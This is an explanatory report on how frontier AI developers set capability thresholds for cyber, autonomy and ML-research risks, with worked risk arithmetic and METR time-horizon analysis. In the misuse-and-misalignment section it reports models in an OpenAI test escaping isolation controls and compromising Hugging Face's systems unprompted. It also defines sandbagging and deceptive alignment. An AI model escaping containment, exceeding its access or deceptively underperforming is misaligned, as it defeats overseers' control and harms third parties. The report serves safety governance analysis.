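# Critical capability levels for autonomy, cybersecurity and machine-learning research in frontier AI risk frameworks

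## Why AI developers set capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said in advance that an AI model will need stronger safeguards. Developers publish these thresholds in documents meant to prevent severe harm, usually with titles such as "frontier safety framework". OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, or machine-learning (ML) research, the work of making AI systems more capable. A few concern autonomy, a model's ability to pursue a task over a long period without a person directing each step.

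### From language model to agent

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a frontier model as one that has a large training data set, can do a wide range of distinct tasks, and has general reasoning and agentic abilities near or above those of Google's other models. On its own, such a model only turns an input into an output. It becomes an agent when developers add a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns. For example, when a user asks an agent to fix a faulty program, the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the error message, and the model uses that message to write another command. The loop continues until the program works or the budget runs out.

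Anthropic (2026) notes that language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote its first framework in September 2023. By February 2026 they could browse the web, run code, operate computers and take many steps on their own. A threshold therefore has to apply to a model together with the software that people might build around it, known as scaffolding. Version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, already included in a model's capabilities anything it could gain from reasonably foreseeable scaffolding and fine-tuning (further training on narrower material).

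### The if-then commitment

The basic commitment is that if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place. Anthropic chose this form because it was planning for risks that did not exist when it wrote the policy but could emerge quickly. Applying the strictest safeguards to a weak model would be burdensome and bring little benefit, but a developer that waited for harm to appear would act too late. Tying safeguards to capability avoids both problems, provided that someone can tell when a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic gives the example of a model skilled enough in biology to help create dangerous weapons, which would need stricter protection against misuse and theft.

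When a model reaches a threshold, its developer normally tightens security around the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who obtains them may be able to remove its safeguards. The developer also limits deployment, for example by adding filters, monitoring use or allowing fewer users, and most developers commit to withholding a release if those limits are inadequate.

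Anthropic also hoped that writing thresholds down would change behaviour, its own included. Staff would have to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and rivals might adopt similar policies. Crossing a threshold would also produce evidence that could help persuade other companies and governments to act. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that the internal pressure had worked. It had built classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, to meet its standard for chemical and biological risks, and had activated the standard's safeguards in May 2025. It also credited the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to adopt similar frameworks. Those frameworks did come later, but Anthropic's example was only one possible influence. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) attributes the concept to METR itself, a nonprofit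 that tests models for dangerous abilities. The policy mostly did not produce agreement about the risks, because models came close to thresholds without clearly passing them, leaving Anthropic with weak evidence to persuade others.

### The frameworks and their versions

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December, and Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its framework on 17 May 2024. That same month, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more have since done the same.

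By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier AI safety policies, and METR compared them. Nine contained capability thresholds; those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA did not. All twelve described safeguards for deployment and eleven described security for model weights, but only eight gave conditions for halting development. The policies most often covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Advanced persuasion, deceptive alignment (a model pretending to share its developers' aims) and autonomous replication (a model copying itself across servers and earning the money to keep running) each appeared in fewer policies.

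Setting capability thresholds began as a voluntary practice but now has some legal force. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and describe in it the thresholds they use to identify potentially catastrophic capabilities. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so they must add a new tier if a model reaches the highest one.

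The leading developers have all revised their frameworks since METR's comparison or begun to do so:

- Google DeepMind is on version 3.1, of 17 April 2026, which was still the latest on the list in Google DeepMind's *Our approach to safety* in late July.
- Anthropic is on version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026. Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.
- OpenAI's last numbered version is the second, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), of 15 April 2025. It was under revision by August 2026.

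OpenAI's position is the least settled. On 18 August 2026 the company said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the highest thresholds in it (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). A separate Frontier Governance Framework, published in May (OpenAI, 2026), explains how the company's practices meet Californian and European rules and keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. OpenAI has described newer practices in posts on its website. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September, it called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, and said it was still working on a framework to codify this.

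Revisions have changed the responses that these commitments require as well as the thresholds that trigger them. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, of February 2026, separated the measures that the company plans to take regardless of others from stricter ones that it recommends to the whole industry but cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still commits to delaying development in some cases, for instance if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

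OpenAI has a similar but narrower provision. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but it must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The reasoning about competitors is coherent, but it means that nobody can tell from a crossed threshold alone exactly which safeguards will follow.

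### Four vocabularies

Developers often use different terms for similar ideas, and they sometimes use the same term to mean different things. The table lists the terms used by four developers and shows which domains have a formal threshold. Meta's entry is based on METR's comparison, so it describes Meta's framework as of December 2025.

| Developer | Terms for its thresholds | Autonomy | Cybersecurity | ML research |
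|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (version 3.1) | Critical capability level (CCL); tracked capability level (TCL) for lesser risks | No CCL; a related TCL for stealth and situational awareness | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI (version 2) | High; Critical | No; a subject of research only | Yes | Yes, as "AI self-improvement" |
| Anthropic (version 3.4) | Capability threshold | Only as one element of a threshold for misaligned AI | No | Yes, as "automated R&D" |
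| Meta | Moderate, high and critical risk thresholds | No | Yes | No |

"Critical" is the term most likely to mislead, because Google DeepMind and OpenAI use it differently. Google DeepMind's critical capability levels (CCLs) mark the point at which a model, without mitigations, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026 it added tracked capability levels below them, for harm that is significant but not severe. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two levels for severe harm. A model at High could amplify existing pathways to such harm, and one at Critical could open unprecedented new ones. High requires safeguards before deployment, while Critical also requires them during development. A Google DeepMind CCL is thus arguably closer to OpenAI's High than to its Critical.

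Meta defines its thresholds by how much a model contributes to a particular catastrophic scenario. The moderate and high levels depend on uplift, which is how much the model improves someone's ability to carry out the scenario compared with not having it. At the critical level, the model would uniquely enable the scenario, and Meta says it will stop development if it cannot mitigate the risk.

None of the four developers has a formal severe-harm threshold for autonomy alone, although Google DeepMind and Anthropic began with one. OpenAI lists long-range autonomy and autonomous replication as Research Categories, areas that could pose severe risks but do not yet meet its criteria for formal tracking. The developers differ on cybersecurity. METR recorded cyber operations among the threats that Anthropic's policy covered in 2025, but version 3.4 of the policy has only four thresholds: two for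 chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. Anthropic says the policy focuses on its highest-priority catastrophic risks, and it handles other concerns elsewhere, so the lack of a cyber threshold does not mean that the company ignores cyber risk.

### Capability, propensity, safeguards and risk

A capability is something a model can do. For example, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. A propensity is something a model tends to do. A model may be able to sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test, yet never do it. Safeguards prevent or limit harm from a model's capabilities and propensities. For example, a classifier can block an answer about weapons even though the model still has the knowledge. The remaining risk depends partly on circumstances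 outside the model. Google notes that a small private release may pose substantially less risk than a large public one.

Google DeepMind first assesses a model's inherent risk, the risk before mitigations, by comparing the model's capabilities with its thresholds. It then applies safeguards and assesses the residual risk. Better safeguards therefore cannot move a model back below a critical capability level, but they may make a model above one acceptable to release. If the company finds that a model has reached no threshold, it treats the risk as acceptable for further development and deployment without the second assessment. If it underestimates a model's capabilities at the start, it could therefore deploy a dangerous model without assessing the residual risk.

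A model's propensities matter much more when the concern is what it might do by itself than when a human attacker supplies the intention. For Google DeepMind's stealth and situational awareness level, a model can be acceptable to deploy if the company judges it very unlikely to have dangerous propensities. The European code also allows companies to include propensities and risk estimates in their tiers. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends on use as well as ability, because it applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Whether a model meets that threshold could therefore depend on where a company deploys it.

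Residual risk can also be absolute or marginal. Absolute risk is all the risk that remains after mitigation, and Anthropic commits to analysing it for each threat in its periodic risk reports. Marginal risk is what one developer's model adds to the risk from existing models. Google allows for marginal risk when deciding whether a release is acceptable, because another model probably adds little risk if equally capable ones are already publicly available with few mitigations. A release could therefore become easier to justify because a competitor was careless, even if the model and its safeguards had not changed.

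### Misuse and misalignment

A model can cause harm through misuse or misalignment. In misuse, a person uses the model to do damage, as when a criminal group uses one to break into a company's network. The group might be an ordinary customer of the developer or might have stolen the model's weights. In misalignment, the model itself pursues an aim or takes an action that its developers did not intend. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an example from the company's internal cybersecurity tests in 2026. Models with reduced safeguards got past the controls isolating them and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had instructed them to target it.

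The two routes require safeguards in different places. Filters on a public product can hinder a malicious customer, but they don't affect a model working inside the developer's own network. Google DeepMind therefore requires deployment safeguards against misuse only when it releases a model outside the company. For machine-learning research and misalignment, it also requires them for high-risk internal uses, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of November 2026, divides safeguards similarly: containment during research; alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use; and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release.

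Machine-learning research capability could lead to harm through either misuse or misalignment. Someone who stole a model skilled at AI research could use it to build more powerful systems, and a misaligned model doing such research for its developer could influence how the company trains its successors. Cyber skill can also contribute to either kind of harm, though Google places its cyber threshold under misuse alone. An incident like the one at Hugging Face, which began inside a developer's own tests, would fall under Google's separate level for stealth and situational awareness.

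## How a threshold is derived from a route to harm

A developer sets a threshold by working backwards from a harm. It considers who might cause the harm and what steps they would have to take, then identifies the steps they cannot manage today. The threshold is the point at which a model could supply what is missing. Google DeepMind has published a method for this, and OpenAI has published tests for deciding which dangers need a threshold.

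### Google DeepMind's method

Google described the method in 2024 and has kept it since. The company picks a risk domain, traces the main paths through which a model could lead to severe harm, and defines the critical capability level as the "minimal set of capabilities" that a model needs for those paths.

Google picks domains using its own lists of risks, its staff's expertise and outside research. It also considers what its models can do, what they tend to do and what tools and access they have. By 2026 it had chosen four domains: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and machine-learning research together with misalignment.

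Tracing the paths by which a model could lead to harm is called threat modelling. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes the goal as a realistic account of the most plausible pathways to harm and the damage to expect from each. In its 2024 analysis of cyberattacks, for example, Google noted that a severe attack on an important target took expertise and effort at every stage. A model good at programming and using tools could help an amateur through the difficult stages. Google therefore set one of its levels at the point where a model could enable an amateur to carry out such an attack.

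The most difficult stages of an attack matter most. As a hypothetical example, suppose an attack has four stages, and an amateur has a 90% chance of completing each of the first three but only a 1% chance of completing the last. The whole attack then succeeds about 0.7% of the time. A model that made the first three stages certain would raise that figure only to 1%, while one that raised the chance of completing the last stage to 50% would raise it to about 36%. The minimal set for this path is therefore whatever ability the last stage requires.

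The set of required abilities has to be minimal because an unnecessary requirement would exclude dangerous models. For example, if Google also required fluent conversation, a model that could complete the attack but conversed badly would fall below the threshold. If the set left out a necessary ability, the threshold would include models that could not complete the attack.

Outsiders can check only part of this reasoning. In 2024, Google published a short rationale beside each level. In version 3.1 of its framework, Google explains the security level it recommends for each threshold but says less about why it set the threshold there. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the frontier, includes a space for the developer to describe how it determined its thresholds.

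### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI has a separate procedure for choosing its domains. It makes a capability a Tracked Category, with formal thresholds, if the resulting risk passes five tests, which it based partly on Meta's framework:

1. **Plausible.** Someone can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm in that area.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
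3. **Severe.** A plausible scenario in that area would cause harm that meets OpenAI's definition of severe.
4. **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers by using existing tools without frontier AI. OpenAI gives the tools available in 2021 as an example of the comparison.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People would feel the harm immediately, or it would be inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

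OpenAI says it sets a high bar for severe harm to focus attention on the worst harms, and that its other safety measures cover many smaller ones. A familiar kind of harm can still pass the "net new" test. Criminal hacking predates frontier AI, for example, but a large increase in the number of attacks, or a large fall in their cost, would count as new.

In 2025, OpenAI used these tests to split up its earlier Model Autonomy category. It kept self-improvement as a Tracked Category because a rapid acceleration in AI progress would be new, hard to follow and possibly impossible to reverse. It moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to its Research Categories because it considered their threat models too immature. Nuclear weapons also became a Research Category, partly because nobody can fully study their development outside classified settings. Even a grave risk can therefore lack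 a threshold if the developer cannot measure it.

OpenAI develops a threat model for each category and uses it, rather than the five tests, to set the thresholds for the High and Critical levels. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, approves the threat model.

### The parts of a threshold sentence

A complete threshold would specify the actor who receives help, the task, the target, how much of the work people still do, the baseline for comparison and the scale of harm. Most actual thresholds omit some of these. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons is one of the fuller examples. A model reaches it if it gives a novice meaningful help, beyond what unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would provide, that enables them to create a known threat. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic technical background in the subject.

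The table compares that threshold with OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement and with two of Google's cyber levels, one from 2024 and one from 2026.

| Part | OpenAI: biological and chemical, High | OpenAI: self-improvement, High | Google: cyber autonomy (2024) | Google: cyber uplift (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor helped | A novice | Every OpenAI researcher | Not stated | Not stated |
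| Task | Create a weapon | Assist with research engineering | Carry out opportunistic attacks | Help with high-impact attacks |
| Target | Known threats only | Not applicable | Organisations with limited security | Not stated |
| Human involvement | The novice does the work, with help | Researchers do the work, with an assistant | None | Not stated |
| Baseline | Tools available in 2021 | The same researchers in 2024 | Not stated | A world without generative AI |
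| Scale of harm | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Severe |

Changing any one part can move the threshold. If OpenAI replaced the novice with an expert and changed nothing else, few models would qualify, because an expert needs little help to make a known weapon. At its Critical level, OpenAI therefore also changes the task, so the model must enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. In 2024, Google also paired amateurs with known threats and experts with novel ones.

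How much a model must do without human involvement also depends on the target. People with limited expertise could already attack poorly defended organisations in 2024, so a model that merely helped them would have added little. Google still set a level for fully automating such attacks, because automation would make them much cheaper and let attackers launch them at scale. A model that met this level might still fail to automate attacks on organisations with reasonably strong defences, the kind of target OpenAI specifies in part of its High cyber threshold.

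Google's two levels for weapons of mass destruction differ mainly in the scale of the resulting harm, which would be severe at one level and only significant at the other. Both concern help for attackers with low to medium resources. Google does not put a number on "severe" or "significant".

OpenAI does give numbers, but they differ between its documents. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, its legal compliance document, covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's dollar figure is in the hundreds of billions, more than a hundred times larger. The upper two of the *Frontier Governance Framework*'s three cyber tiers nevertheless repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical wording almost exactly. One would expect lower thresholds, because a smaller harm should generally take less capability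 to cause.

The definition of severe harm therefore seems to have little direct influence on where OpenAI sets its capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI partial credit for defining severe harm in its Preparedness Framework, but found no explicit link between the definition and the thresholds. It also said the definition should be more specific about how many thousands of people it meant.

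### What the model is compared with

Uplift is measured from a baseline, so its size depends on which baseline is used. OpenAI's biological threshold uses the tools available in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. For misuse, Google uses a world without generative AI. These baselines are similar, but they could diverge. Suppose that in 2025 a company released an excellent conventional program for finding software flaws. The program would belong in Google's baseline, because it uses no generative AI, but it would not be among the tools of 2021. If an attacker's uplift were measured against 2021, it might therefore include improvement that came from the program instead of the model.

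For self-improvement, OpenAI sets the baseline at what its researchers could do in 2024, when they already had chatbots and coding assistants. The help those tools gave therefore does not count towards the threshold. With a 2021 baseline it would count, so a weaker model could reach the threshold.

All of these baselines stay fixed as models improve. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, instead defines capability thresholds "relative to existing tools", which could mean that the baseline moves as tools improve. With a moving baseline, a series of small steps may never trigger a response. If each year's model made attackers 20% more effective than the last, no single release would look dramatic, but after five years attackers would be about two and a half times as effective as at the start.

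Measuring against a fixed baseline captures that accumulation, but it also flags a model that is only as capable as those anyone can already download. Google and OpenAI allow for this later, when they judge whether safeguards are sufficient.

Fixed baselines also become harder to observe. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated cybercrime without useful AI mostly from somewhat dated statistics, from before attackers had widely adopted AI, and asked experts to review the results. Such figures will become less informative as attackers and defenders change how they work.

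### Thresholds for tasks and thresholds for harm

Some thresholds describe a task, while others describe a harm. One of Google's levels for machine-learning research applies when a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. Testing this would be laborious, but evaluators could see whether the model can do the work. Google's 2026 cyber level applies when a model's help with attacks is enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Testing the model alone cannot show this, because the harm also depends on the attackers and their victims.

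*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains how risk thresholds could be used to set capability thresholds. A developer or regulator would first decide how likely and how severe a harm may be before the risk is unacceptable. It would then model the paths to that harm and find the capabilities at which the risk would exceed the limit. Other industries already set such limits. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours.

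According to Koessler and colleagues, AI companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, but not how likely it was to do so. That can make a threshold too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may improve its defences. "Expected harm" accounts for likelihood because it means the probability of harm multiplied by its size. However, Google does not say how much expected harm is too much. It is also unclear whether the expected total must itself be severe, or whether a model need only add to the chance of attacks that would each be severe.

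A simple version of the calculation is:

*expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success*

The numbers in this example are invented. Attackers make 50 attempts a year, each success causes $100 billion of damage, and without AI 0.1% of attempts succeed. One assessor expects a model to raise the success rate to 0.5%, and another expects the same model to raise it to only 0.2%. In the last row, the model instead makes attacks cheaper but no more likely to succeed.

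| Case | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Expected harm per year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50 | 0.1% | $5 billion | – |
| Higher estimate | 50 | 0.5% | $25 billion | $20 billion |
| Lower estimate | 50 | 0.2% | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Cheaper attacks | 250 | 0.1% | $25 billion | $20 billion |

If the limit were $10 billion of added harm a year, the two assessors would disagree about whether the model had crossed it. It would take years of experience to show which estimate was closer because, if each attempt is independent, the chance of a year with no successful attack is about 78% on the higher estimate and 90% on the lower one.

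Murray and colleagues did a much fuller version of this calculation for nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. They multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that every necessary step succeeds and the damage from a success. For ransomware attacks on small companies, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI at different levels of ability would change these factors. The researchers defined each level by the hardest task a model could solve in one of two sets of hacking problems. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again.

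The experts' estimates of probabilities varied less than their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no obvious upper limit. The researchers also had a language model make the same estimates while playing five experts. Its probabilities were close to the human ones, but it put some quantities up to 70% lower. After the estimates were multiplied together, the human and simulated figures for the added risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions, but argue that the figures are still useful because experts can see precisely where they disagree.

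This is a serious problem for a threshold that depends directly on expected harm. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that risk thresholds should be specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to reach the same conclusion. Thresholds based on tasks are more likely to meet that standard, but the link between the task and the harm can go out of date. For example, if companies learned to repair software flaws within hours, the ability to exploit them would become less dangerous, but the threshold would stay the same.

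Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds to make decisions. This seems the better arrangement while the estimates remain so uncertain. The developer can revise the estimates as conditions change, and its testers still have a definite capability to test for.

### When several sets of abilities lead to the same harm

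A harm may have several "minimal sets" of necessary abilities, although the phrase suggests only one. An attacker who wants to shut down a power company could find an unknown flaw in its software and write a program that exploits it, or trick an employee into revealing a password and then move through the network with ordinary tools. If the developer had traced only the software route, a model that was excellent at deception but poor at finding flaws would fall below the threshold, even though it could enable the same shutdown.

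Basing the threshold only on the abilities that the two routes share would not solve the problem. Both may require the attacker to avoid detection, but a model that can do only that cannot complete either route. Requiring every ability from both routes would be worse, because a model that could complete one route would still fall below the threshold.

A developer can instead list the alternatives separately. OpenAI joins alternative conditions with "or" in several of its thresholds, and in 2024 Google had separate cyber levels for automating simple attacks and for helping amateurs with sophisticated ones. A list covers only the routes the developer has thought of, and it can miss combinations. Murray and colleagues distinguish attackers who can try every technique from those who must choose one. Suppose a threshold is set at a 15% chance of success on either of two routes, and a model gives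 an attacker a 10% chance on each. The model is below the threshold on both routes, but an attacker who can try both has a 19% chance of success if the routes are independent.

A model can also make up for limited skill with volume. In the invented example above, making five times as many attempts added the same expected harm as raising the success rate fivefold. Murray and colleagues found no single factor behind the added risk across their nine kinds of attack, because AI increased both the number of attacks and their effectiveness. A threshold based on harm can cover all of these routes without listing them, including routes that nobody foresaw when writing it. But assessors still have to recognise a route before they can include it in their estimate.

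## Agency, tool use, reasoning and scientific understanding

Many routes to severe harm draw on the same few general abilities, so a model that improves at one of them may move closer to several thresholds at once. In 2024, Google wrote that assessing risk in its domains would involve evaluating "cross-cutting capabilities" such as agency, tool use and scientific understanding. By April 2026, it had added reasoning to the list.

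### What the four capabilities are

The 2024 framework listed its examples without defining them. In common usage, the four capabilities are roughly these:

- Agency is the ability to pursue a goal through many steps, choosing each one in light of what has happened so far.
- Tool use is the ability to choose and operate things outside the model, such as a search engine or a program that runs code.
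- Reasoning is the ability to draw correct conclusions from the available information and to notice when an argument fails.
- Scientific understanding is the ability to apply knowledge of a field, including a sense of which effects matter and which a researcher can ignore.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on a problem that requires all four capabilities. The agent has to find the width of the dominant disturbances that develop just above a flat plate when a fluid flows over it. It needs scientific understanding to choose the right equations, tool use to write and run a program that solves them, and reasoning to interpret the output. It also needs agency to reach the answer without hints, for example by refining a simulation that gave unstable results.

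A model can have some of these abilities without the others. A chatbot that cannot run code might explain the equations for a physics problem perfectly but be unable to simulate them. An agent that programs well but understands little physics might choose the wrong equations and simulate them correctly. Sustained tool use and agency together come close to what Google called autonomy in 2024, which it described as a capacity for agency and flexible tool use over long periods and across many domains.

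Most tests require several of these abilities, so a single score rarely measures any one of them separately. Evaluators can learn more by removing a tool and seeing what changes, or by reading records of failed attempts.

### Long chains of steps

A harmful project usually takes many steps, because each stage of a cyberattack, for example, contains many smaller actions. If every step must succeed, and each has the same independent chance of doing so, then

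*chance of finishing = (reliability per step)^(number of steps)*

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, while one that is 99.9% reliable completes it 90% of the time. The two would look almost identical in a short test, since the first fails on average once in 100 steps and the second once in 1,000. The first agent has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, and the second a task of about 693.

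This calculation assumes that any error makes the whole chain fail, but an agent may notice a mistake and fix it. An agent that fixes half its errors effectively halves its error rate. The table shows the chance of finishing chains of different lengths.

| Errors per step | Share the agent repairs | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1% | Half | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
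| 1% | Nine in ten | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | None | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An agent that fixes nine in ten of its errors does as well as one that makes a tenth as many and fixes none. This is one reason a model's score on single questions may not predict its performance as an agent well.

However, an agent can recover from an error only if it first detects it. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could carry out whole physics research projects. Some agents checked their work by a method that relied on the same wrong assumption as the work itself, so the check could not expose the mistake. Others noticed that something was wrong but kept adjusting the wrong part of the program.

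Some errors are also impossible to undo. For example, an attacker whose target notices the intrusion may get no second attempt. If 10 of the 100 steps are like this, and the agent repairs nine in ten of its errors in the other 90, its chance of finishing falls from 90% to about 83%, and most of the risk of failure comes from those 10 steps. A developer studying a route to harm therefore needs to know both how many steps there are and which ones allow a second try.

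### METR's time horizon

METR measures tasks by human working time rather than by number of steps. Counting steps is awkward because one agent may do in a single command what another does in five. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given probability. The usual figure is the 50% horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The time horizon mainly measures agency, though the tasks also require tool use and reasoning.

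To find the horizon, METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, and for others it relies on estimates. It then gives the model a scaffold, adjusts the setup on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the model six times on each task in a larger set. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of human time. One way to write it is

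*chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)*

where *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's method, put 80% horizons at about a fifth of the length of 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *b* of about 0.86. With that slope, a model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks and 23% of 40-hour tasks. Its 99% horizon would be about three minutes, but this is an extrapolation. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more short tasks. The estimate still shows that a headline horizon can be much longer than the tasks a model could complete with the reliability needed for an attack that allows no second chance.

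Failures in the data are also less random than the simple chain calculation assumes. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If six attempts at a task were independent coin flips, only about 3% of tasks would show all successes or all failures. The outcome therefore depends in large part on whether a task contains something the model cannot do, and trying again does little to fix that.

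A 10-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 10 hours, not to how long a model works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's human testers come to each task with little context, so their times are closer to those of a new employee than of someone who knows the project well. The tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which makes them tidier than most real work.

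### The latest horizons and their limits

Time horizons grew quickly in 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. In January, Cotra had forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with roughly a one-in-five chance of more than 40.

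Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cited a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably at the usual 50% success rate. That would put it near the top of Cotra's range. Faisal also reported that the length of tasks that AI could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months.

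METR had needed harder tasks for some time. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, of which only 31 took people eight hours or longer. When a model solves nearly every task in a suite, there are too few failures to estimate precisely the task length at which its success rate falls. Cotra's 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Small choices in the analysis also matter more in this range. METR (2026) explained in March that correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. The November update added much longer tasks, which should help, although METR has most often had to estimate human times for long tasks.

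Those human times are also a source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis treating them as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 40 hours could really be 17 hours or 92. At the current pace, that factor corresponds to about four months of progress. METR's results are therefore fairly reliable for how fast models are improving, but could be several months off in either direction for when a model passed a particular horizon.

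Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor also doesn't necessarily raise its difficulty by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

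The post *How to game the METR plot* makes a more basic objection. It argues that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from assuming a logistic curve, because a new model that solves one more task will nearly always continue it. A model's horizon is close to a restatement of the share of tasks it solves, but the curve does not determine how many more tasks each new model solves or how soon it appears, so the speed of the trend is still informative. The post also objects that developers train models on the kind of work these tasks involve, so horizons on other kinds of work may be shorter. This objection is harder to answer.

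### Scientific understanding in theoretical physics

Chandra and colleagues wanted to test calculations that working physicists need. They asked experts for problems from current research whose answers were easy to check, hard to guess and absent from the literature, and collected 50 across 11 areas, from fluid flow to gravitation. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, but a specialist in a neighbouring area would take much longer.

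Many contributors adapted a problem from a recent paper so that the published answer no longer applied. One such problem concerns black strings, extended relatives of black holes. The solver has to find a paper on the five-dimensional case, rework its equations for four dimensions, and write a program that solves them and handles the points where they break down. One of the paper's authors needed about a day to do this.

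The researchers supplied values for the physical quantities in each problem so that every answer became a number or a list of numbers that a program could check. Five agents attempted all 50 problems twice, once with web search and once without, and could run code both times. Most problems had an eight-hour limit, and the agents got no hints.

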